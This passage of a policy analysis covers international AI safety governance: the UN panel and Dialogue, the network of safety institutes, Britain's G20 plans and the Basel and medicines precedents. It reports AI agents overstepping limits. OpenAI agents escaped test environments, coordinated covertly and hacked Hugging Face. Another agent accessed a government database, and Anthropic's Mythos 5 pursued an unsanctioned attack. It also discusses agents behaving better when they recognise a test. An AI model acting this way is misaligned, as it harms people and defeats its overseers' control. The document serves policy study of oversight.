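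One speaker in Geneva argued for a minimum of practical compatibility between countries in testing, incident reporting and other areas, which countries with fewer resources could introduce in stages, according to a UN transcript. Developing countries also need help with evaluations, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. Urvashi Aneja, who directs a research studio in Goa, described the lack of capacity to oversee AI as one of the least-discussed divides between countries.

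More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written comments before the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). A government with no staff who can run a model will probably gain more from training than from another test score. The Network already has some suitable teaching material in its July guidance, which its members wrote partly for new evaluators.

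The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs have a harder task than the first pair because they must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The first co-chairs acknowledged that governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance.

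One of the new co-chairs is South Korea's ambassador, Jihoon Cha. The South Korean institute belongs to the Network, so it could brief him on what evaluators can and can't measure before governments start negotiating the wording. This wouldn't require an agreement between the Network and the UN.

### Reviewing evidence, producing it and negotiating over it

Before the UN panel, an international group of independent experts had already reviewed the science of AI safety in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads. The first edition appeared in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries. Like the panel, the report brings together scientific evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*.

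The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concentrates on the most general and capable AI systems, while the UN panel must also assess AI's benefits and its effects on work, culture and democracy. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the report's secretariat, and the UN's digital office coordinates the panel's secretariat. Unlike the report, the panel has a mandate from the General Assembly.

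The two reviews risk duplicating each other's work, since both need scientists who can judge the same studies. Having one person lead one review and co-chair the other should make it easier to divide the work. It also makes the second review a less independent check on the first than their separate origins suggest.

An institute creates evidence when it tests a new model, while these reviews weigh evidence that already exists. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the British institute does both. Governments at the Dialogue then have to decide how to respond to the evidence, which depends on their interests and values as well as on science.

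| Task | Who does it | What they need | What they produce | What they cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess published science | The UN panel; the International AI Safety Report | Research that others have done | Reviews of what scientists know and dispute | How a new model behaves before anyone has tested it |
| Produce new test results | The Network's institutes | Access to models, computing power and technical staff | Scores, logs and testing methods | How much risk a society should accept |
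| Negotiate among states | The Dialogue | Instructions from governments and a shared account of the facts | A summary and, in 2027, possibly common understandings | Whether a technical claim is true |

### An example: losing control of AI agents

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

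The UN panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said three conditions could lead to it: a misaligned goal (one that differs from what people intended), the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had occurred together in a real system.

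The panel's work shows what a scientific review can add to a single alarming case. Its members separated what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that agents will remain controllable. They compared the incident with wider research and with safety practices, such as incident reporting, in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity.

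A review of one incident can't show how often a different agent would break its limits, but an institute could measure that. Suppose, for illustration, that an institute gives an agent 500 tasks in a simulated office network, where the quickest way to finish each task is to use a password the agent isn't allowed to use. The agent obeys the rule in all 500 runs.

This is a good result, but the true rate of violations could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. If a company gave the agent 10,000 similar tasks, it might see up to about 60 violations. The agent may also have recognised the test and behaved better than usual. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that Britain's institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

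If the agent had used the password in 50 of the 500 runs, the institute would have clear evidence of a fault. It would also need to study how much damage an agent could do with the password, because a violation in a simulation does not by itself show that people would lose control.

On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Neither the panel nor the institute could decide what obligations governments have to each other when an AI agent crosses a border like this. At the Dialogue, states could discuss whether a government that learns of such an intrusion should warn the affected country, how quickly, and what evidence it should preserve.

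An institute could advise on which records investigators need, and the panel could review how well similar rules work in other industries. Setting a deadline for warnings would be a political choice, because governments would have to weigh faster warnings against keeping their own investigations secret. Even if all 193 states agreed on a deadline at the Dialogue, it would not bind them.

### American objections and the replies

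The United States objects to both UN bodies. Before the vote on the panel in February 2026, its representative called them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also accused the UN of trying to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, developed the argument at the Security Council on 23 September. He supported international dialogue but rejected a global regulator, and told other governments to regulate on behalf of their own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He saw no reason to pause frontier AI development or constrain it with new global structures, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects'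 globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*.

Supporters of the UN's role gave different reasons. Uruguay, speaking in February for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, wanted frameworks that guarantee those countries a fair part in shaping AI's future. Spain, also speaking for Costa Rica, argued that AI makes states depend on one another in ways no state can govern alone. The EU welcomed the panel in a statement that Australia, Canada and South Korea joined.

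China went further at the Security Council, where its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a consensus-based global governance system to be set up as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency response measures, according to CNews. He described the opposing position as an attempt by "some major powers" to preserve their technological superiority. China has its own interest in this argument, since it has a full voice on AI at the UN but none in the Network, which it does not belong to.

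The American objection is weak against the panel, which cannot regulate anyone or recommend a particular law, but stronger against the Dialogue. Governments came to Geneva to exchange views, but before the New York meeting they are supposed to agree on priorities for governing AI. Kratsios had warned against this kind of drift from dialogue towards governance. Still, the United States can refuse to join any common understandings, and these would leave each government free to write its own laws.

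The Network's members are also divided over the panel. Four of them welcomed it in the EU statement, or five counting France, which the EU represented. The United States was the only member to vote against the appointments, and none abstained. Testing itself is less divisive. Kratsios told the Security Council that the US government had worked with leading AI developers to test and evaluate new models, so the US objection concerns who controls the results and what follows from them.

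### Finlay's proposal to link the institutes and the panel

On the day the panel published its preliminary report, Finlay proposed linking the institutes' work with the panel's. She heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies and civil society groups, and she helped lead the Geneva session on safe AI. She wanted a wider range of countries to help define what evaluators measure and how. She left open whether the link should be an exchange of papers, a joint working group or something more formal.

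A link to the UN panel would make the Network's choice of tests more legitimate. The Network's ten members now decide which risks and languages deserve attention. The panel's members come from every region and might notice harms that no institute has looked for. If they named a missing test as a priority, institutes could answer the complaint that they study only rich countries' concerns.

The institutes' findings would also reach more governments. Few ministries without technical staff will read a paper on how to grade a model's answers. Such ministries are more likely to hear about it if the panel explains why it matters at a meeting of 163 delegations.

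The panel would benefit from shared measures. If one study counts every attempt by an agent to break a rule and another counts only successful attempts, the panel can't combine their results or say which agent is safer. Finlay compares current AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests. The Network could propose a standard way to report violations that researchers anywhere could use.

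Slowness, the usual worry about the UN, is less of a concern for the panel than for the Dialogue. The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident about two months after the attack. But if institutes needed 193 governments to endorse their measures, they would get one opportunity a year, and any government could ask for vague wording in return for its consent. Any link between the institutes and the UN should therefore be with the panel's scientists, and test methods should not be chosen in the Dialogue.

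Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. The panel exists to inform every government, so it could make little use of the institutes' confidential results on unreleased models. In the same article, Finlay calls for open scientific infrastructure, arguing that openness makes progress verifiable. That is a good principle for testing methods, but if it were applied to every result, the institutes could lose their access to new models.

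Rivalry between states could block a formal agreement. The American institute can hardly sign a partnership with a panel whose creation its government opposed. Some researchers also want much stronger powers for institutes than Finlay does. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a treaty under which an international network of institutes could pause the development of dangerous models. American officials could see a formal UN link as a step towards such a treaty, even if the panel's mandate gives it no such power.

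A modest version of Finlay's proposal avoids most of these problems. Individual institutes could send the panel their published results and methods, with a plain account of what each result does and does not prove. The panel could tell them which gaps in the evidence most limit its conclusions, and each institute could decide whether to run tests to fill them. Institutes would not have to share confidential results, and the American institute would not have to take part.

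Britain's institute is well placed to begin, because it already works with Bengio on the International AI Safety Report. But if only Britain sent material, the panel would mainly learn what British testers consider important. Kenya's experience writing tests and checking answers in Kiswahili, or Singapore's experience leading multilingual tests, would be at least as useful to a panel meant to serve every region. The panel's next annual report has to be ready for the Dialogue in May 2027, so institutes that want to influence it would need to send their material early that year.

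## Leaders' summits and the G20: institutes under political direction

Britain launched the first AI safety institute around the time of a summit of world leaders, and the Network grew out of another. Leaders have since given the institutes money, an audience and help obtaining models from companies, all of which they can withdraw. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree on AI principles in 2027 and has asked the British institute to help prepare them.

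### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The narrow agenda covered the risks of frontier AI, such as misuse, loss of control and harm to society, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Before the meeting, the government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, which it presented as the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*.

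At Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes, and 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with four more joining later. The companies promised to publish protocols explaining how they would test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks. By the time *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* appeared, 12 companies had published a policy, though some developers had begun to publish before Seoul, so the summit was not the only cause. An institute can check a company's conduct against its published policy, but publication alone doesn't prove that the company follows it.

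The next two hosts widened the agenda. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and covered safety alongside work, culture and innovation. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later and emphasised using AI for development.

Other leaders' meetings changed in the same way. At their June 2025 summit in Canada, the G7 leaders issued a statement on "AI for prosperity", and their main projects were to speed up the use of AI in government and small businesses. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, saw a wider retreat from safety and suggested that rapid progress had made governments more eager to profit from AI. By the autumn of 2026, after several incidents with AI agents, safety was back in leaders' speeches. An institute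 that changed its research plan after each summit would have changed direction twice in three years.

### Summits and research conferences

In 2024 CSIS advised the Network's members to keep using the summits even though the summits were covering more topics. The advice was reasonable because ministers who attend can commit staff and money that technical officials cannot.

The members have followed it only in part. They used the Paris and India summits to publicize work they had done elsewhere. They presented their multilingual test in Paris, and shortly before the India summit they published eight points of agreement on testing, which came out of a meeting two months earlier in San Diego, alongside the NeurIPS research conference. They completed their first joint guidance in July 2026 alongside another research conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul.

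Research conferences have practical advantages for a group with few experts. The AI Security Institute (AISI) was already presenting its own research at NeurIPS in 2025, as its publications page, *Updates on AISI's work*, shows, so its researchers had a reason to travel there anyway. In Seoul, according to AISI, the members showed each other evaluation tools and discussed the difficulties of testing agents, with industry leaders and civil society groups present. The audience at such a meeting can dispute a scoring method, and the hosts don't need a declaration that every leader will sign.

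Few ministers attend machine learning conferences such as ICML, and without ministers involved, testers can lose sight of what the tests are for. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform, who will make it and what result would change it. Evaluators need to talk to policymakers, as well as each other, to answer those questions.

CSIS was right that the Network should not abandon the summits, but its members have not needed a summit to make progress. They agreed on their most substantial text, the guidance of July 2026, without a leaders' meeting.

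### The dispute over access to models

Leaders have more influence over an institute's access to models than over its methods. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, a new Anthropic model, for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. No law required Anthropic to share the model. A year earlier, AISI's director had said that developers shared unreleased models because they wanted to know about any dangers in their software, Hersey (2025) reports in *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*. His explanation did not account for cases where a developer's own government objects to the sharing.

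In early September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Members of Parliament questioned Burnham about it, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. AISI's published letter about Mythos 5.1 confirmed the newspaper's main claim. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by NDTV Profit.

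On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to hold new models back from AISI until a US review was complete. Bloomberg published a similar report that month. This part of the account relies on press reports. The Indian Express noted that British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. It is also unclear from the reports whether Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 for the same reason.

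The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had reversed course on its request that AI developers not share models. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Narayan, the British AI minister, made his announcement about the latest models the next day.

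Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the interruption may have been longer or shorter. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while Bloomberg had named OpenAI and Anthropic in its report of the American request. His announcement therefore doesn't establish that AISI received the model it had been refused.

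The effect on AISI's work is also uncertain. The institute kept publishing throughout, and on 28 September it released a study of how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved in simulated attacks. But OpenAI had begun releasing the model more than three weeks earlier. Delays do the most harm to testing before release, when a developer can still change a model easily.

Suppose a developer gives outside testers three weeks before a release, and a US review takes up the first 17 days. British testers would have four days left. They could run a set of prepared questions, but they would struggle to attack the model's safeguards, report the weaknesses and test the repairs. The developer could postpone the release, but a competitor might go ahead with its own.

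Voluntary access therefore depends on the developer wanting the test and the developer's government not blocking it, and an institute controls neither decision. Membership of the Network did not help, even though the American institute is also a member. Narayan warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

One answer is to make access compulsory. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's rules. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, points out that voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety.

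A British law would help AISI more with a reluctant company than with a reluctant foreign government. Companies based in the United States or China build most of the leading models. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit. If Washington did this again while British law required access, a company could comply with both governments only by not selling the model in Britain.

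AISI also has to show that it can test models safely. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, it found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It disclosed the incident, changed its security arrangements and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack. The press accounts do not link this to the American request. Even so, a developer could reasonably ask how an institute contains the models it tests before handing over a more capable one, even if the institute had a legal right of access.

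### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham set out his plan at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, soon after the dispute over Mythos 5.1. He said elected governments should take the fundamental decisions about AI and promised to make the subject central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Koopman (2026) reports in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that he wanted a single set of global principles and standards covering safety, transparency and access to powerful models.

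Burnham's model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into practice at home (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*, 2026). In the same speech, he described Britain as an "honest broker" and praised AISI's work with the United States and the leading AI laboratories.

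He gave more detail on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament. He proposed a "Manchester Compact", which G20 leaders would agree at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four principles. People should stay in control of AI systems and be able to notice problems and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents. Independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage those risks. The public should benefit from AI, for example through science and medicine.

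The compact is a British proposal, and the G20 has not agreed to it. The principles are also too general to test, so the institutes could help if leaders decide to make the principles more precise.

| Proposed principle | What institutes could supply | What governments would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Tests of whether an agent obeys an instruction to stop, and whether its operators notice when it does not | How often a failure is tolerable, and for which uses |
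| Transparency and incident reports | A definition of a reportable incident and a list of the records to keep | Whether reporting is compulsory, and who receives the reports |
| Independent assessment | Testing methods and minimum skills for assessors | Who counts as independent, and what access they get |
| Public benefit | Evidence on how reliable a system is in a particular use | Which benefits to pay for, and who should receive them |

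To illustrate the first row, again with invented figures, suppose an institute orders an agent to stop in 1,000 trials and the agent obeys 990 times. A company that gives 1,000 such orders a day could expect about ten failures a day. That might be acceptable if the agent sorts holiday photographs, but not if it runs a hospital's computer network. The institute can estimate the failure rate and describe the possible damage, but leaders would have to say who may accept that risk on the public's behalf.

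The presidency could also produce other texts. The Commons committee has asked for evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety in 2027, which would presumably bind its parties more firmly than a compact. On 4 December, King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles to technology executives at Buckingham Palace. Industry backs them, but they are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

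The government has also described two ways of reaching an agreement. At the UN, Burnham asked for one set of global standards. The National reports that the government wants to use the presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing". A coalition could move faster and agree on more, but it would not be a G20 agreement, and the countries most likely to stay out may include those with the most capable developers.

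### The proposed technical standards

On 12 October, AISI published a post on the technical practices it considered most urgent. It observed that AI had improved faster than several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems. It was especially concerned about risks that now emerge during development. A developer's staff may give an unreleased model access to code and computers, so a test just before release can come too late.

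AISI planned to develop these practices with the companies that would use them, and with governments and other partners. It would draw on three years of testing frontier models and on work with other technical bodies, including its American counterpart. The practices would be voluntary but could later inform formal standards.

American guidance from the same month is one example of such practices. The American institute and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent acts without instruction and undermines its operator's controls. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down the unwanted behaviour, notifying the government, and confirming that the agents are contained before they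 resume work. Britain and the United States could probably agree on much of this without settling their argument over regulation.

Burnham's government then set AISI a deadline to publish proposed international technical standards for discussion before the G20 leaders met near Miami in December 2026, according to IBTimes UK. AISI's publications page listed no such document on 25 November, and on 4 December Burnham was still planning to present his ideas to the G20 in Florida later that month. So there is no sign that the proposals had appeared by early December, and even once published they would be one institute's suggestions, not formal standards.

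The Network has no announced role in the proposals. According to IBTimes UK, the job would go to AISI alone, although Britain coordinates the Network. AISI could reuse the Network's July guidance on running and reporting tests. But that guidance covers automated tests of language models, while AISI's October post is mostly about what happens inside a company during development. The Network's ten members have not yet agreed on a text on that subject, and their planned work on agents would help with only part of it.

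Britain is also working on standards with Canada. In the joint statement on their renewed partnership, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the two governments list Burnham's G20 promise among the steps that led to this work. Working in pairs is quick, but an evaluator in Kenya or Japan may receive a finished text that two other members wrote. The British and Canadian institutes could avoid this by showing drafts to the whole Network before their governments present them elsewhere.

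### Washington and Beijing

The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a G20 agreement could cover the developers of most leading models. But each government has its own reasons to distrust a British text.

The United States has already used its own G20 presidency to promote a different approach. Shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, G20 representatives meeting in North Carolina unanimously backed the Carolina Principles, which advise governments to make rules sector by sector, avoid creating new AI regulators and consider what is lost by delaying useful products. The guidelines are not binding, and the leaders were due to consider them in December, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Since the support was unanimous, Britain backed them too.

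The Carolina Principles also call for governments and companies to work together more closely in vetting new technologies. This is compatible with institutes that test models by agreement and do not regulate, but less so with compulsory independent assessment, if that is what Burnham intends.

Trump was more hostile to global rules at the UN, where, hours before Burnham spoke, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said America would encourage the technology. His government's actions have been less consistent than his speeches. In October it reportedly restored Britain's access to models, and a new US task force said developers must report security incidents. Incident reporting may therefore be the part of the compact that the US government finds easiest to accept, provided the reports go to national authorities rather than a global body.

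Chinese objections concern who controls the technology. In the week of the North Carolina meeting, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over AI, and criticised Anthropic for denying China access to the company's most powerful models. The post carries less weight than a formal statement, but it is consistent with the Chinese ambassador's complaint at the Security Council that month. China might welcome common technical standards and still reject a draft written by an institute that works closely with American companies and the American government.

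Security also limits what AISI could offer the G20. According to Cyprus Mail, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November that an AI-powered attack could hit the country's critical infrastructure within two years, and considered China the state best equipped to carry one out. China and Russia both belong to the G20. AISI could give all G20 members a method for reporting incidents or documenting a test, but not its techniques for breaking a model's safeguards.

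Technical contact with China doesn't have to wait for leaders. In May 2026, researchers met for an International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The steering committee listed in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) included scientists from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab alongside colleagues from North America and Singapore. They took part as individuals. China also nominated a representative to the panel that advises the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fort's idea of bringing China into standards work could start with such contacts, since they don't commit any government to anything.

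### What leaders' backing brings, and what it costs

Leaders can get quick answers from companies. The Seoul commitments brought 20 developers into one scheme within a few years. When AISI's access was in danger, reportedly because of another leader's government, ministers could raise the matter with Washington, which technical staff could hardly have done alone. Narayan gave some of the credit for the breakthrough to a meeting of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles.

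Political attention can also bring in new supporters. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has called for more international cooperation in testing new models. Banks and their supervisors have practical uses for such tests, and their interest may continue after a summit ends.

A compact signed at Manchester would come near the end of Britain's presidency, so later hosts would decide how much attention to give it. The G20's record on AI is somewhat reassuring. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that every presidency kept a cooperative tone and built on earlier work. But the subjects changed with the hosts. Saudi Arabia concentrated on the pandemic, Italy on labour rights and Indonesia partly on tourism. Agreeing on cooperative language also did not require any of these governments to open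 a model to outside testers. The institutes need methods that stay stable for years, so they would be unwise to let those methods depend on a yearly agenda.

Close ties to a leader can make technical advice look partisan. Burnham's government has moved responsibility for AISI to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. This should help the institute's warnings reach the people who can act on them more quickly. But the move also makes AISI's findings harder for an opposition party or a foreign government to distinguish from the prime minister's policy.

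Before the hearing on 30 November, AISI wrote to Burnham that it believed AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them, but that it remained "highly uncertain". At the hearing, Burnham read out the caveat and then said that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord*, which is based on a Reuters report, attributes the tipping point phrase to Burnham in the text and to the institute in a heading. An institute can reduce such confusion by publishing its own letter and evidence when the politician speaks.

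Britain's institute has so far come through a change of governing party well. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, created it, and Labour governments have kept it. The American institute has also survived a change of party, but it has been renamed twice and told to defend American technology against foreign regulation. A Network that includes both has good reason not to tie itself to any one leader's programme.

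The other members also risk appearing to support a British plan. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would publish best practice on evaluation at the institutes' next meeting, according to a Reuters report in ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The document published in July was written jointly by ten members and based largely on American guidance. If AISI now puts proposed standards before the G20, other governments could easily assume that the Network supports them. The American institute might then have to publicly distance itself from work it had helped to produce.

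The Network can avoid most of this if Britain keeps its two roles apart. AISI should publish the G20 proposals in its own name and state which parts come from guidance that all ten members have approved. Other institutes could then support the remaining parts individually, or not at all. As coordinator, Britain should also let the members finish their work on agents after the Manchester summit if the methods aren't ready by then. A rushed method could end up in the compact, and the next G20 presidency might have no interest in correcting it.

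## Two precedents: bank supervisors and medicines regulators

Bank supervisors in the 1970s and medicines regulators in the 1990s faced much the same problem as the Network. Each group started with a few rich countries and no treaty, and had to work out its relations with bodies that had more members or more political authority. Both groups stayed separate from those bodies, and countries that had no part in writing the groups' standards came to use them.

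### How the Basel Committee works

In June 1974 Bankhaus Herstatt, a small German bank that traded currencies around the world, collapsed and caused large losses at other institutions. At the end of that year the Group of Ten (G10) countries, with Switzerland and Luxembourg, set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*. The Committee's first agreement, in 1975, divided responsibility for a bank's foreign branches between supervisors in its home country and those in the host country.

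The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, hosts the Committee and provides its secretariat, though most of the secretariat's professional staff are on temporary loan from the Committee's members. The Network has no comparable host.

Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, members decide by consensus. Their decisions have no legal force, but members promise to write the standards into their national rules by an agreed date and to let the others review the result. They must send officials senior enough to commit their institutions, and they must publish every draft standard for public comment, normally for 90 days. A group of central bank governors and heads of supervision oversees the Committee and endorses its major decisions.

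The Basel Committee's best-known standards concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose money. In 1988 the Committee set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily than safe ones. Members had until the end of 1992 to apply the rule. According to the Committee's own history, virtually every country with internationally active banks introduced it, including non-members.

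### Basel III, from draft to national law

The financial crisis of 2007–09 showed that banks had too little capital and too little ready money. The Committee's response, Basel III, went through these steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2009 | The Committee issues its first measures to strengthen the existing capital rules, Basel II |
| September 2010 | Governors and heads of supervision announce higher minimums, two months after an agreement on the overall design |
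| November 2010 | G20 leaders endorse the standards in Seoul |
| December 2010 | The Committee agrees on the standards and publishes them |
| 2013 to 2019 | Period for phasing in most of these reforms |
| December 2017 | The Committee publishes the final elements |
| January 2023 | Agreed start date for the final elements |
| March 2026 | About 75% of member jurisdictions have applied the final elements or will do so shortly |

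Experts had worked out how much capital a bank needs, and governors who understood the figures had already accepted them, so the G20 leaders did not have to do that work themselves. The leaders added political weight, which made it harder for any one country to back out.

Their endorsement still could not make countries act on time. The 75% figure comes from the Basel Committee (2026), more than three years after the agreed start date. The United States is among the late countries. In *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) noted in May that the American proposal had no deadline, which would make it hard for banks' risk teams to get the resources to prepare. The Federal Reserve was still preparing to finish its rules on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

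Several bodies press members to adopt the Committee's standards. The Committee reports on its members' progress to the G20 leaders. It also belongs to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 to coordinate financial regulators and standard setters and to promote the use of their standards. Between 2012 and 2016 the Committee reviewed every member jurisdiction's rules on risk-based capital. Its reviews of Basel III rules found 98 flaws, most of which national authorities have since addressed, according to *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*.

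The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank use a different text, the Committee's core principles for banking supervision, when they assess a country's financial system. The Committee wrote the principles in 1997, after the G7 finance ministers called for effective supervision in emerging markets, and supervisors from outside the G10 played a large part in drafting them. The principles cover areas such as a supervisor's powers and early intervention, so a country without large international banks can use them too.

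### What went wrong in Basel

Banks that met the Committee's standards still entered the 2007–09 crisis with too much debt. People lost trust in the banks' figures partly because the Committee had let banks use their own models to measure some risks. The Committee later found a worrying amount of variation in the results.

Suppose two banks hold identical loans worth €1,000 million, and one bank's model counts the loans at 50% of their value while the other's counts them at 70%. Under the standard method the loans count in full, so at 8% each bank would need €80 million of capital. Using their models, the banks need €40 million and €56 million. In its 2017 reforms the Committee set a floor for modelled results at 72.5% of the standard result. Once the floor is fully phased in, both banks would need at least €58 million.

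The Network's pilot had a similar problem when three teams gave one AI model different scores on the same reading test. But the institutes had no financial reason to prefer a high or low score, whereas a bank gains from a model that makes its loans look safe. An AI developer that tests its own model also has a financial reason to prefer a particular result.

The Committee's narrow membership was another problem, because about a dozen countries had written rules that many others applied but had no vote on. This arrangement was easier to defend when the members seemed to be the most experienced supervisors, and much harder after a crisis that began in their own banking systems. In November 2008 the G20 leaders called on the main standard-setting bodies to review their membership. In 2009 the Committee admitted the remaining G20 countries, including Brazil, China and India, along with Hong Kong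 and Singapore. The new members had a say in Basel III before the Committee agreed on it.

The Basel Committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, so most countries are outside it. Supervisors from those countries can join a consultative group, attend a conference every two years or observe working groups. Since 1999 the Financial Stability Institute, which the Committee and the BIS run jointly, has also trained supervisors from around the world, according to the BIS's *History*.

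### Medicines regulators and companies at one table

The medicines network started with closer ties to industry. Plans for it took shape at a World Health Organization (WHO) conference of medicines regulators in Paris in 1989, according to the European Medicines Agency. In April 1990 the European industry federation EFPIA hosted the founding meeting of what is now the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH). The founders were the medicines authorities of the European Community, Japan and the United States, and one industry association from each.

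All six wanted to spare companies from repeating the same studies for different regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says in the Federal Register (2025) that ICH guidelines have substantially reduced duplicate clinical studies and prevented unnecessary animal testing. The FDA is a founding member and hardly neutral, but the companies' long commitment to ICH suggests that it has saved them money.

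ICH drew its expertise from both regulators and companies. It needed less political backing than the Basel Committee because its regulators could apply most guidelines under powers they already had. A guideline on testing a tablet's shelf life, for example, does not need endorsement from a leaders' summit.

### One guideline in five steps

E6, ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, covers how to design, run, record and report trials on people. It dates from 1996. ICH issued an addendum in 2016 and decided in June 2019 to revise the guideline again, as version E6(R3). Lindstrom, Bonelli and Szepessy (2020), in *Introduction to the ICH guideline development process*, explain the procedure, which went as follows for E6(R3):

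1. A working group of experts from regulators and industry agreed on a draft. This took almost four years.
2. The regulators adopted the draft for consultation and released it on 19 May 2023.
3. Regulators collected comments in their own regions, and the working group revised the text. The American comment period ran from 7 June to 5 September 2023.
4. The regulators adopted the guideline. Sidley Austin's *US FDA's Adoption of ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2025) gives the date as 6 January 2025, although the FDA dates the regulators' endorsement to December 2024.
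5. Each regulator put the guideline into effect. The EU did so on 23 July 2025, and the FDA published its version on 9 September.

Industry experts take part in the discussions up to step 3, but only regulators sign the final text in step 4, according to EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*. This procedure does not make the guideline law. The FDA tells companies that they may use another approach if it meets the legal requirements.

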